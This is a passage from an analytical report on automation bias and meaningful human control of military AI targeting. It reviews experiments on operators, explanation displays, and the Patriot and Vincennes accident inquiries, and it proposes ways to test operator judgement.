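Many participants couldn't do the task. With clear pictures and no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, where guessing would average 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer to the computer's. People who got every practice round right switched answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

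A military can't use this experiment to set the pass mark for an operator course on AI, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already knew different amounts about AI and did not train anyone. If the curve did apply to training, a short course might make a novice rely on AI more.

### Choosing which missile to redirect

The Tactical Tomahawk is a US Navy cruise missile that operators can redirect to a new target in flight. While it was in development, Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should recommend which missile to redirect. They trained 64 engineering students for an hour and a half and gave each two problems on paper. A table listed the missiles that could reach a new target and the time left to redirect each one. In one problem, the table also had circles that ranked the missiles, with a black circle for the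 best.

Half of the students also received a piece of intelligence that the software could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong. A careful student would have noticed the conflict and overruled the ranking.

The ranking made the students significantly faster but no more accurate overall. They gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong (p = 0.024), and Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the aid probably biased the students. But the students who got wrong advice also had to consider an extra fact, which made their problem harder. Some of them might have missed that fact even without the ranking. Each student also made only one decision with the aid.

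The researchers responded by changing the design. Their next prototype would still find every missile that could reach the target, which is tedious for a person, but would not rank them. Changing the design seems a better response to such an experiment than telling operators to be careful. In the running example, the equivalent would be to show the operator vehicles worth checking without labelling any of them "rocket launcher".

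Trained people can make the same mistake. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than pilots without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was not.

### Does more time improve judgement?

None of these experiments varied only the time allowed, so none can support a minimum decision time. Horowitz and Kahn cut the limit from 10 seconds to 7 in their harder rounds, but they also hid more of the aircraft. People switched answers about 3 percentage points more often in those rounds, and we can't tell which change was responsible.

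The Tomahawk students took about as long to decide when the advice was wrong as when it was right, so an observer could not have identified the bad recommendations from decision time alone. A long decision is not necessarily a good sign either. The slow operators in Endsley and Kiris's experiment took longer because they had lost track of what was happening.

Operators may also spend the time on other tasks. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reports an experiment in which 42 Navy personnel used a computer simulation of the Tomahawk console. A simulated superior sent them questions in a chat window, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed. They were told repeatedly that redirecting missiles was their highest priority and answering chat messages their lowest. Many nevertheless answered all their messages before dealing with an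 urgent new target.

Operators who were still chatting ten seconds after an alert had lower scores for speed and accuracy. The correlation was modest, at −0.29, and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory. The reported p-value of 0.008 fits about 84 observations. With one observation for each of the 42 people, it would be about 0.06, so the analysis apparently counted each person more than once. The behaviour is still a problem for a requirement based on time, because if a console logs 20 seconds between a nomination and a decision, the operator might have spent 17 of them typing.

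The US Air Force has tested far more realistic planning aids with professional battle managers, who assign aircraft and weapons to targets, and reports of those trials have concentrated on speed. In the summer of 2025, AI tools produced recommendations in under 10 seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without AI, according to *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* (Shephard Media). A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that the tools drew up attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of the plans would not work. *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the best of several tools in a later trial was faster than military professionals and made fewer errors. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes another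 trial that also found faster decisions.

These tools may well be useful, but if battle managers receive 30 times as many options in the same period, they have a thirtieth of the time to judge each one. To find out whether they still judged the options well, the Air Force would have to count how many unworkable plans they approved.

The missing experiment on time limits would not be difficult to run. Testers could show operators the nominations from the running example for 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds, chosen at random, and calculate their d′ at each limit. If d′ rose up to 20 seconds and then levelled off, there would be some justification for a 20-second allowance with that screen and those targets.

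### Is there a usable limit on workload?

The Navy operators in the Tomahawk simulation controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time. With 16, they did significantly worse on all three measures of performance. The percentage of time they were busy was a good predictor of the decline, which became serious at 70%. Air traffic controllers show a similar drop when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

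The effect on operators' awareness of the situation is less certain. One analysis found that this awareness also fell significantly with 16 missiles. Cummings reported no significant difference between periods of high and low workload in the same simulation, and suggested that the questions might not have been sensitive enough or that the chat window might have distracted people.

Of the numbers in these experiments, 70% is the best candidate for a threshold. The participants were Navy personnel, the task was realistic, and the researchers suggested that the figure could apply more generally, though one simulation can't show that it does. The limit of 16 missiles is much less likely to apply to other systems, because one person might handle 20 with a better screen and only 10 with a worse one.

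But the 70% limit only covers how busy operators are, so an operator can meet it without thinking. In the running example, someone who approved all 1,000 nominations after 2 seconds each would be busy for only 7% of the shift. Very low workload is also dangerous because bored people stop paying attention, but none of these studies established a minimum. An engineer could therefore use the 70% limit to reject a console that overloads its operator, but would need a count of missed errors to show that operators of the other consoles were exercising judgement.

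### What happens when errors become rare

Good targeting software might be wrong once in 1,000 nominations, and an operator who has never seen it fail has little reason to expect a failure. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This suggests that better software could make its operators worse at catching the errors that remain. The finding does not establish how much worse, or at what error rate the problem begins.

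The military experiments can't fill this gap. The aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time, so anyone who knew its record would have done best to ignore it. Skitka's aid was closer to a usable product. It gave six wrong instructions in 100 events, and her students obeyed most of those six.

It is also hard to test how well operators catch rare errors. If the software makes one error in 1,000 nominations and an operator reviews 1,000 in a shift, the operator will need 50 shifts to see 50 errors. Planting all 50 in a single shift, as in the running example, is faster, but an operator who sees a wrong nomination every ten minutes will probably become suspicious and catch more errors than in real use. A tester could avoid this by having 50 operators each work one shift and planting a single error late in each. This would cost more than testing one operator, but the operators' state of mind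 would be roughly what it is in real use.

### Do training and accountability reduce automation bias?

Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students, working alone or in pairs, to find out what would help. During training, some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group learned that people tend to follow automated aids too readily, how this leads to errors, and how to avoid them.

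The students who learned about automation bias obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Ordering students to check did not make a significant difference (3.31), and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside every instruction. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent.

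The warning therefore cut one kind of error by about a third. A state might well provide a briefing like this in response to the Geneva draft's clause on automation bias, and it would be worth doing. But the students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. They also flew immediately after the training, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted a week.

A second crew member did not help either, which suggests that adding another approver to a targeting system may not help. The second crew member, a student, had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments, much as a busy colleague would have other duties.

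The evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. In a post hoc analysis, however, pilots who felt accountable did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the same pattern in students and commercial pilots. Those who considered themselves accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

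Careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. If so, a commander who signs a form making the operator responsible will change very little. However, accountability did help in one experiment. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. They made more errors with the less reliable aid, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. The experiment was small, and few armies would buy an aid that is wrong 40% of the time.

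### From the laboratory to a pass mark

The experiments that counted obedience to wrong advice produced very different rates.

| Participants | Task | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Skitka's first experiment | Simulated flight | 65% |
| Students whom Skitka warned about automation bias | Simulated flight | 43% |
| Young members of the public (Kahn and colleagues) | Aircraft identification | 18% |
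| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Aircraft identification | 8% |

The young public also did far better than Skitka's students, so the table does not prove that soldiers are eight times as careful as students. The tasks also differed. Skitka's students received an instruction while they were busy steering, whereas people in the aircraft experiment gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Committing to an answer first may have made them less willing to change it. If that explains even part of the gap, a designer could make operators record their own identification before the software's label appears. This would take time, but a test team could easily find out whether it works.

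The limit in the running example allows an operator to approve up to 5 of the 50 wrong nominations. At their rate of 8.3%, the cadets would approve about 4 and narrowly pass. At the top of the confidence interval, they would approve 6 and fail. However, the operator in the example sees the label first, so the cadets' result can't justify the limit or show that trained people could meet it.

Professional crews can show automation bias too. Skitka mentions a companion study in which it persisted among pilots flying in pairs, and the Navy operators who answered their chat messages first were doing a task close to their real job. Crews do know their equipment and targets far better than students do, and they know that a mistake can kill someone. But the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes and the students' flights lasted just over an hour, so neither group was eight hours into a shift,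 and neither faced an enemy who had disguised a rocket launcher as a vegetable lorry. It's hard to say which of these differences matters most, and a real crew could make errors more or less often than the participants in the table.

To set a limit on automation bias, a weapons programme will have to measure that bias in its own crews, using its own display, late in a shift and after the software has been correct for hours.

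## Experiments on explanations and on measuring control directly

Showing operators the software's reasons counters automation bias only if they check those reasons, and experiments suggest that they often don't. If the software labels a lorry a "rocket launcher" because of the pipes on its roof, an operator who checks that reason should be able to spot the mistake.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

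Much of the evidence comes from doctors, who, like the operator in the running example, judge images that software has already labelled. In one experiment, 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some of the advice came with a local explanation, about the particular image, and some with a global one, about how the AI works in general. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported how often the physicians' diagnoses were right.

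| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global | 85.3% | 26.1% |

If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, local explanations would lead to higher overall accuracy, about 89% compared with 82%. But the physicians still misdiagnosed about three-quarters of the cases the AI got wrong, and local explanations did not help them in those cases.

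Signal detection analysis suggests why. If we count a right diagnosis after wrong advice as a correct rejection, and a wrong diagnosis after right advice as a mistaken rejection, then d′, which measures how well physicians told good advice from bad, is roughly 0.7 with local explanations and 0.4 with global ones. Both scores are poor, and the calculation is rough because a physician can reject wrong advice and still misdiagnose the patient. Local explanations may have helped physicians tell good advice from bad, but they also made physicians more willing to agree with whatever the AI said. The researchers also noticed that physicians with local explanations tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was right.

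The form of the explanation also matters. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested written explanations, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the software) and both together on 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding the maps reduced it. Perhaps fluent text is persuasive by itself, and the maps help by making people look at the relevant part of the image.

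*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni et al., 2023) tested several forms of explanation in a game and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, although they made people faster and often more accurate overall. In another study, however, physicians who saw a language model's reasoning for a diagnosis were better at correcting its errors.

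*Explanations Reduce Overreliance* (2022) proposes a reason for the disappointing results. In most earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task without help. For example, if an AI answers a question about a passage and adds a written justification, checking the justification can be as tiring as reading the passage, so people may accept the answer without doing either.

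On this account, a good explanation makes an error much easier to find. In the running example, a paragraph about vehicle classification probably wouldn't do this. A photograph of a real rocket launcher shown beside the lorry, with the roof outlined in both, might let the operator spot the difference in two seconds. A test team could time operators with and without the photograph.

Recent work leaves the size of automation bias uncertain. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that research on the bias in modern AI workplaces is still limited. A breast-imaging experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* had only six readers and an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. The researchers said the experiment showed the direction of the bias but not how often it would occur in practice.

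### Displays for people who command unmanned vehicles

Military researchers have had more encouraging results with displays that explain a plan. Many of these displays follow a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. In this model, an operator needs to know three things about a software agent: what it is doing and planning, why, and what it predicts will happen.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, participants gave orders to a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. An agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan for every mission. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency. Performance improved as transparency increased, and the researchers found no added drawbacks. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) studied similar displays in a base-defence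 task. They examined response time, workload and whether people's trust matched the agent's reliability.

The second plan may have contributed to the better result by giving operators something to compare. An operator who sees the single label "rocket launcher" can only agree or object. Designers of the system in the running example could also show the software's second-choice label, such as "goods lorry", and test whether operators catch more errors. The benefit might not carry over, because choosing between routes for a drone is a different task from recognising a disguised vehicle.

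### What makes an explanation sufficient

Definitions of explainability usually describe the software. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, a 2024 collection edited by the psychologist Jan Maarten Schraagen, adopts a definition that counts an AI agent as explainable if it can give details or reasons that make its functioning clear. A system could meet this definition and still mislead its operator. For example, a screen that shows "long tubes on a flat roof" makes the software's functioning clear but still leaves the lorry driver in danger.

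An explanation is sufficient if it lets the operator judge the system's recommendation correctly. Ratings of satisfaction or trust can't measure this, since an operator who approves the lorry because of those tubes may well consider the explanation excellent.

Under the explanation requirement in the running example, the operator must correctly sort at least 90 of 100 nominations, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong. The requirement rightly measures performance, but it has two faults. An operator who approves all 50 right nominations could pass while also approving as many as 10 of the 50 wrong ones. Operators might also score 90 from the image alone, in which case the explanation contributed nothing. Separate limits for the two kinds of error would fix the first fault, and a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation would fix the second.

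### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting machine advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The simplest measure is therefore a pair of rates, one for each kind of advice. If operators record their own answer before they see the software's, testers can also find out what the advice changed:

$$R_{\text{accept}} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

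$$R_{\text{resist}} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

Suppose the operator in the running example first judges all 1,000 vehicles without the label. Of the 950 that the software gets right, the operator gets 150 wrong and corrects 120 of them after seeing the label, so $R_{\text{accept}}$ is 80%. Of the 50 that the software gets wrong, the operator gets 40 right and keeps 30 of those answers after seeing the label, so $R_{\text{resist}}$ is 75%. Someone who always follows the software has an $R_{\text{accept}}$ of 100% and an $R_{\text{resist}}$ of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

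These measures leave out people who were already right and had no reason to switch, which was apparently the trouble with the West Point figures on rejecting good advice. But they also leave out the 10 vehicles that the operator and the software both got wrong from the start. If the operator approves those, they add 10 wrong attacks without affecting either score. A pass mark should therefore use the final decisions, and the two ratios can help designers find out what went wrong. A draft might read:

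> Forty trained operators shall each review 100 nominations on the screen intended for use, during the seventh hour of a shift, with 28.8 seconds for each. Five of each operator's nominations shall be wrong, and the software shall give its usual explanation for every nomination. Together, the operators shall reject at least 180 of the 200 wrong nominations and no more than 114 of the 3,800 right ones. No operator shall approve more than three of their five wrong nominations. A second group of 40 operators shall review the same nominations without explanations, and the first group shall reject at least 20 more wrong nominations than the second.

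Without the limit for each operator, the group could pass even if four people approved everything. The margin of 20 reduces the chance of passing by luck. If the groups rejected 180 and 160 wrong nominations, the gap would be nearly three times its standard error, assuming independent decisions. If the second group did so well that no explanation could add 20 correct rejections, the designers could probably drop the explanation and give the operators less to read.

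The testers should take the errors from trials of the actual software, because a planted error with an absurd explanation would be too easy to catch.

### TNO's triage experiments

Some researchers have tried to measure human control itself. At TNO, the Dutch institute for applied research, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, put seven health professionals in charge of a simulated emergency unit during a pandemic. They had to send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each professional triaged 16 patients alone and then a new set of 16 under each of three arrangements:

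- Advice: the software recommended a decision and showed survival chances, but the professional made every decision.
- Division: the software kept the ordinary cases and passed the moral dilemmas to the professional, who could overrule this division.
- Autonomy: the software decided every case according to the professional's answers to an earlier questionnaire, and the professional could only watch.

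The questionnaire gave people a form of control in advance, rather like a commander's limits on a weapon. The software gave each patient 1 to 3 points for the severity of their symptoms, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of four factors (age, profession, gender and family situation) on which the professional had expressed a preference. A patient with 2.5 points went to intensive care. A moderately ill patient who started with 2 points could therefore get there by matching the professional's preferences on three factors but not the fourth.

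The researchers suggested three ways to measure meaningful human control: how people experience it, whether the team follows ethical guidelines, and whether the team follows the person's own moral values. This first study covered only experience. The professionals thought aloud as they worked, and interviewers then asked them about time pressure, responsibility and discomfort, using short questionnaires as prompts.

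The professionals felt most in control when the software only advised them, and five of the seven ranked that arrangement first. When they divided the patients with the software, they liked being able to overrule it but struggled to keep track, because its decisions used up beds they needed. Their average rating for feeling responsible fell slightly, from 4.58 to 4.16 out of 5. When the software acted autonomously, they felt neither in control nor responsible, although it was applying values they had chosen.

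The advice arrangement shows how a feeling of control can mislead. The professionals said they had adequate control, yet when the software disagreed with their first opinion, many took this as a sign to change their decision. They assumed its advice reflected what doctors generally do. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. But the advice came from ten non-experts who had assigned care to the same patients with no limit on beds. The same problem could also undermine designs that make operators think first, since forming an opinion doesn't help if people give it up as soon as the software disagrees.

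The professionals also seldom read the explanations because they were in a hurry, although they all called them useful in interviews. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," said one. The explanations would therefore have scored well in a satisfaction survey even though the professionals mostly ignored them.

Seven people are too few for firm conclusions. They also went through the arrangements in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected their views, and the researchers did not report whether anyone's triage decisions were good. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a Radboud University thesis, looked at results in a similar task and found that people who worked with a biased adviser that gave no explanations did not correct for its bias.

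### Combining self-report, behaviour and expert judgement

A later TNO experiment used all three measures. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 21 people without medical training. Each participant worked alone first, then under the three arrangements in random order. The researchers reported the measures separately and did not combine them into one score.

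| Kind of control | How the researchers measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Ratings of control, and satisfaction with four decisions shown again afterwards | No significant difference between arrangements |
| Normative | Share of decisions that a medical expert considered consistent with the guidelines | 54% overall; highest under division, lowest when people worked alone |
| Moral | Match between decisions and the person's stated views on age, gender, marital status and profession | Close to zero throughout |

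People rated their control about the same whether they made every decision or none. The paper's summary says they could exercise more control under advice and division, but only the normative results support this. With 21 participants, the experiment could have missed a real difference in how much control people felt they had. One question was also poor because it asked whether care had been well distributed, and a person with no control could agree that it had.

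Scores on the normative measure did differ between the arrangements, but they don't reflect control alone either. People followed the guidelines least when they worked alone, which is when they had the most control. They may have improved later with practice, or the software may have given good advice.

The expert, an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience, judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. Someone who sent a very ill but fit patient to a ward to save the last intensive care bed for a worse case could therefore lose marks for thinking ahead. If lawyers scored an operator's targeting decisions in the same way, they would need to see what the operator saw at the time, including other targets and the time left, and it would help to have more than one lawyer.

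The moral measure failed, and the researchers blamed their questionnaire, which asked for opinions on matters such as age without making people think deeply about them. The scoring probably contributed too, because if a participant favoured married patients, giving one of them intensive care counted as a moral choice even if the symptoms alone justified it.

Measuring operators' sense of control is still useful for finding bad designs. In the first study, professionals who felt they had no role also felt little motivation to supervise. If operators of a weapon report the same, they probably won't intervene when they should, and designers should know that before an accident. A high rating is much weaker evidence of a good design, because people can feel in control while following advice from ten non-experts.

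### A single score for control

Others have combined several measures into one number. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, had 72 people supervise two simulated firefighting robots. Each robot predicted the moral sensitivity of a decision on a scale from 0 to 6 and passed it to the person if the prediction was above a threshold. The threshold was 3.5 for the less autonomous robot and 5.0 for the more autonomous one. In an earlier survey, people had started to feel uncomfortable about a machine deciding at about 4.2, so the researchers treated that as the proper place to hand over. The score for control was

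$$C = \min(a, b, c, d, e)$$

where $a$ is the person's own rating of control, $b$ their awareness of the situation, $c$ their understanding of the robot, $d$ how often they correctly took over or left decisions alone, and $e$ their sense of moral responsibility, all converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 gets 0.5. Taking the lowest value is a sensible precaution, because confidence can't make up for failing to understand the robot. It does assume that 0.5 on a questionnaire is as bad as 0.5 on a quiz about the robot, which nobody has shown.

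People scored higher with the less autonomous robot (p < 0.05), but partly because of the scoring rules. That robot had already handed every sensitive decision to a person, so someone who never intervened got full marks for $d$. With the more autonomous robot, the same person would lose marks for each decision between 4.2 and 5.0 that they left to it. Accordingly, $d$ was the lowest score in 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot and in 1% with the other. Only 53% of participants noticed a difference between the robots, although the less autonomous one handed 71% of decisions to people and the other 19%.

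The explanations also varied. Some people saw no additional information, some saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and some saw the possible consequences of each option. The type of explanation had no significant effect on the overall score (p = 0.17). But people who saw the consequences took more decisions back from the robots, especially sensitive ones when the robot was more autonomous. The overall association between explanation and behaviour was small (Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the researchers did not show that people then made better decisions. It would still be worth testing whether operators look harder at the lorry if the screen mentions its driver.

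### Can people predict when a machine will fail?

An operator who can only veto attacks has to foresee a failure in time to stop it. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), by a Swiss team that included Markus Christen, tested this kind of foresight with a video game in which players land a spaceship between two flags. After playing 30 rounds themselves, 119 students watched recorded landings, some by a human player and some by an AI. They saw between half and three-quarters of each landing and predicted whether it would succeed. They earned money for correct predictions but did not find out after each landing whether they had been right.

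The researchers made the AI and the human equally successful, but students who knew which one was flying predicted 65.9% of the human's failures and only 54.2% of the AI's, where guessing would give 50%. They also predicted 69.8% of the human's successes and 61.6% of the AI's. These figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.9 for the human and 0.4 for the AI, with failure as the signal. Students who didn't know who was flying showed a similar gap, so prejudice against machines was probably not the cause. The AI often landed outside the flags and slid along the ground between them, which people rarely did.

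The students did not realise that they were worse at predicting the AI. Kandul and colleagues consider this especially worrying, because people who don't notice the problem won't ask for a remedy. The experiment tested prediction, not control, because the students couldn't take over a landing. Weapon operators would also have far more than 30 rounds of practice. But a test team could easily copy the method. It could stop recorded engagements halfway, ask operators whether the weapon is about to hit the wrong target, and compare their answers with what happened and their accuracy with how well they thought they had done. A fast abort switch won't help operators much if they can't recognise a failure at that point.

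## What accident investigations found

Official inquiries into air-defence accidents provide evidence about real crews in wartime, which the experiments could not. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after the software reported missiles that weren't there. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's computers had tracked it correctly.

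### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it can't fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the author's more than 35 years of work on the system as an Army psychologist. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, which defended against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army's first guidance, in 1984, was therefore not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed after crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

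Hawley's account and that of Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, give this sequence for the 2003 invasion of Iraq:

- 23 March: Patriot classifies a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew has about a minute to decide. The battery fires and kills both airmen.
- After the Tornado's loss: commanders put the launchers on standby, so that they can take a second look before anything fires.
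- 25 March: a Patriot radar locks on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroys the battery with a missile. Nobody is hurt.
- About a week later: radar interference creates a false missile track. An officer orders the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries are still in automatic mode, so one fires. The interceptor finds no missile, but its seeker finds a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot dies.

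The sources disagree about which mode the battery was in when it shot down the Tornado. Hawley implies that the batteries were already in automatic mode. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, reports that in some of the incidents a person confirmed a wrong identification in semi-automatic mode. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, CSET must be referring to the Tornado. So a rule requiring human approval for every shot might have been in force when the Tornado's crew died.

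The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main faults. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries received little information from other radars and headquarters. Finally, the operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

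That ratio makes such errors hard to find in a test. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500. If every flight carried the same risk, testers who flew 1,000 friendly aircraft past the batteries would have had a 95% chance of seeing no shootdown at all. Yet the two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 targets at which Patriot fired. (Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, apparently by including the F-16, which fired on Patriot and not the other way round.)

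### Which measures would have caught the Patriot problem?

The system would have met a requirement for a minimum decision time. The crew that shot down the Tornado had three times the 20 seconds in the running example, and more time would not have fixed the identification equipment. In the F/A-18 case, the officer who gave the order did not mean to fire, so there was no decision to time.

An override rate would have been no more useful, since in an exercise with only real missiles, neither a perfect crew nor one that trusted the system blindly would have overridden it. Patriot would also have met a 70% workload limit, since its crews' usual problem was boredom. One general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

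Training records would have been misleading, because crews held the certificates they needed even though the Army's own inquiry criticised their training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. The Army had also cut training and the experience level of its crews after 1991. Hawley adds that air defences already had to operate under "positive human control", but that nobody had clearly defined the term and in practice it could mean little more than "having a warm body" at the console.

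A simple test of understanding might have prevented the F/A-18's loss. Testers could have asked officers what happens when a launcher returns to "ready" while its battery is in automatic mode. The answer "nothing, until I give the order to fire" would have shown a dangerous misunderstanding, because the launcher could fire without that order.

Testers could have seeded errors by showing crews friendly aircraft that the software had labelled as missiles, then counted how many the crews chose to shoot down. This would probably have exposed the danger to the Tornado and helped settle a disagreement about the remedy. Hawley puts much of the blame on poor training, whereas Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much better with so little time and information. If expert crews had also failed the test, the Army would have known to fix the equipment first.

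Operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. According to Ding, the system went into service anyway, and nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and guided missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the Aegis recordings with what the crew remembered.

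| Time (GMT) | Aegis data on the airliner | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, just after take-off | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reported a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain planned to fire at 20 miles; an officer called out that it might be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
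| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | Reports that it was descending reached the captain late in this minute |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship fired two missiles; several operators remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet |

The airliner climbed throughout, inside its assigned air corridor. All 290 people on board died.

An operator briefly saw a military identification code, which probably came from a different aircraft and led to the F-14 report. The equipment did not follow a moving target by itself, so the operator may have left it pointing at the airport and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The Aegis tracking data never contained that code.

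The altitude error is harder to explain. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack reject evidence that does not fit. Ding thinks information overload and awkward displays are more likely causes. The large screens in front of the captain could not show live altitude, which appeared as a number on smaller consoles. Aegis also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. An engineer on the project had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

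Operators may also have looked at data for a different aircraft. Aegis had first numbered the airliner's track 4474 and then changed it to 4131. The old number was reassigned to an American naval aircraft far away, which by Ding's account was landing. The official timeline gives some support to the idea that operators confused the two. At 06:52 an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and saw data for an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, but the airliner's speed was about 380.

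### Which measures would have caught the Vincennes problem?

The system would again have passed a test of decision time. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft, but only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Timing only from detection misses this shorter interval, so a tester should also record how long the operator has after the last important change in the information.

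The override rate does not apply here because Aegis did not recommend an attack. The officer advising on air defence recommended one when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and the captain refused. That refusal would have counted in the captain's favour on a test of independent judgement, but the missiles hit the airliner two minutes later.

The Vincennes held the Navy's highest readiness ratings for personnel, equipment and training. In May its crew had completed three exercises on the rules for opening fire, and another in which they had to pick out attackers from other air traffic. Its ratings stayed the same even though one officer in the air-defence team had not finished qualifying for the post and the ship had missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because it left early. Congressional auditors cited by Ding said earlier trials of Aegis had also been too easy, because crews could work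 out roughly when and from where the mock attacks would come.

The system would probably also have passed an explanation test in a quiet room, since the consoles showed the correct altitude, but it might well have failed the same test during a simulated gun battle. The Vincennes was turning hard at 30 knots with one gun jammed, books were falling off desks, and so many people were using the internal voice circuits that it was hard to pass on information. The captain was watching the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. The adviser who relayed reports that it was descending did not check the console directly in front, which showed the correct altitude.

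Workload is therefore the candidate most likely to have revealed the problem in testing, provided that testers made the crew fight boats and identify aircraft at the same time. After the accident, General George Crist, who headed the American command for the region, proposed a similar test. He wanted the Navy to build "measures of human effectiveness" into battle simulations and study how peak overload affected the people in them.

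Even a perfect altitude test might not have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. Crowe stressed that the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, while people in the frigate's control room shouted that it was an airliner. The comparison is only partial, because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and the Sides was not in a gun battle.

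### The same automation under different rules

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. The two systems gave operators almost the same choices. They could identify each aircraft themselves or let the software do it, and Aegis had its own versions of Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

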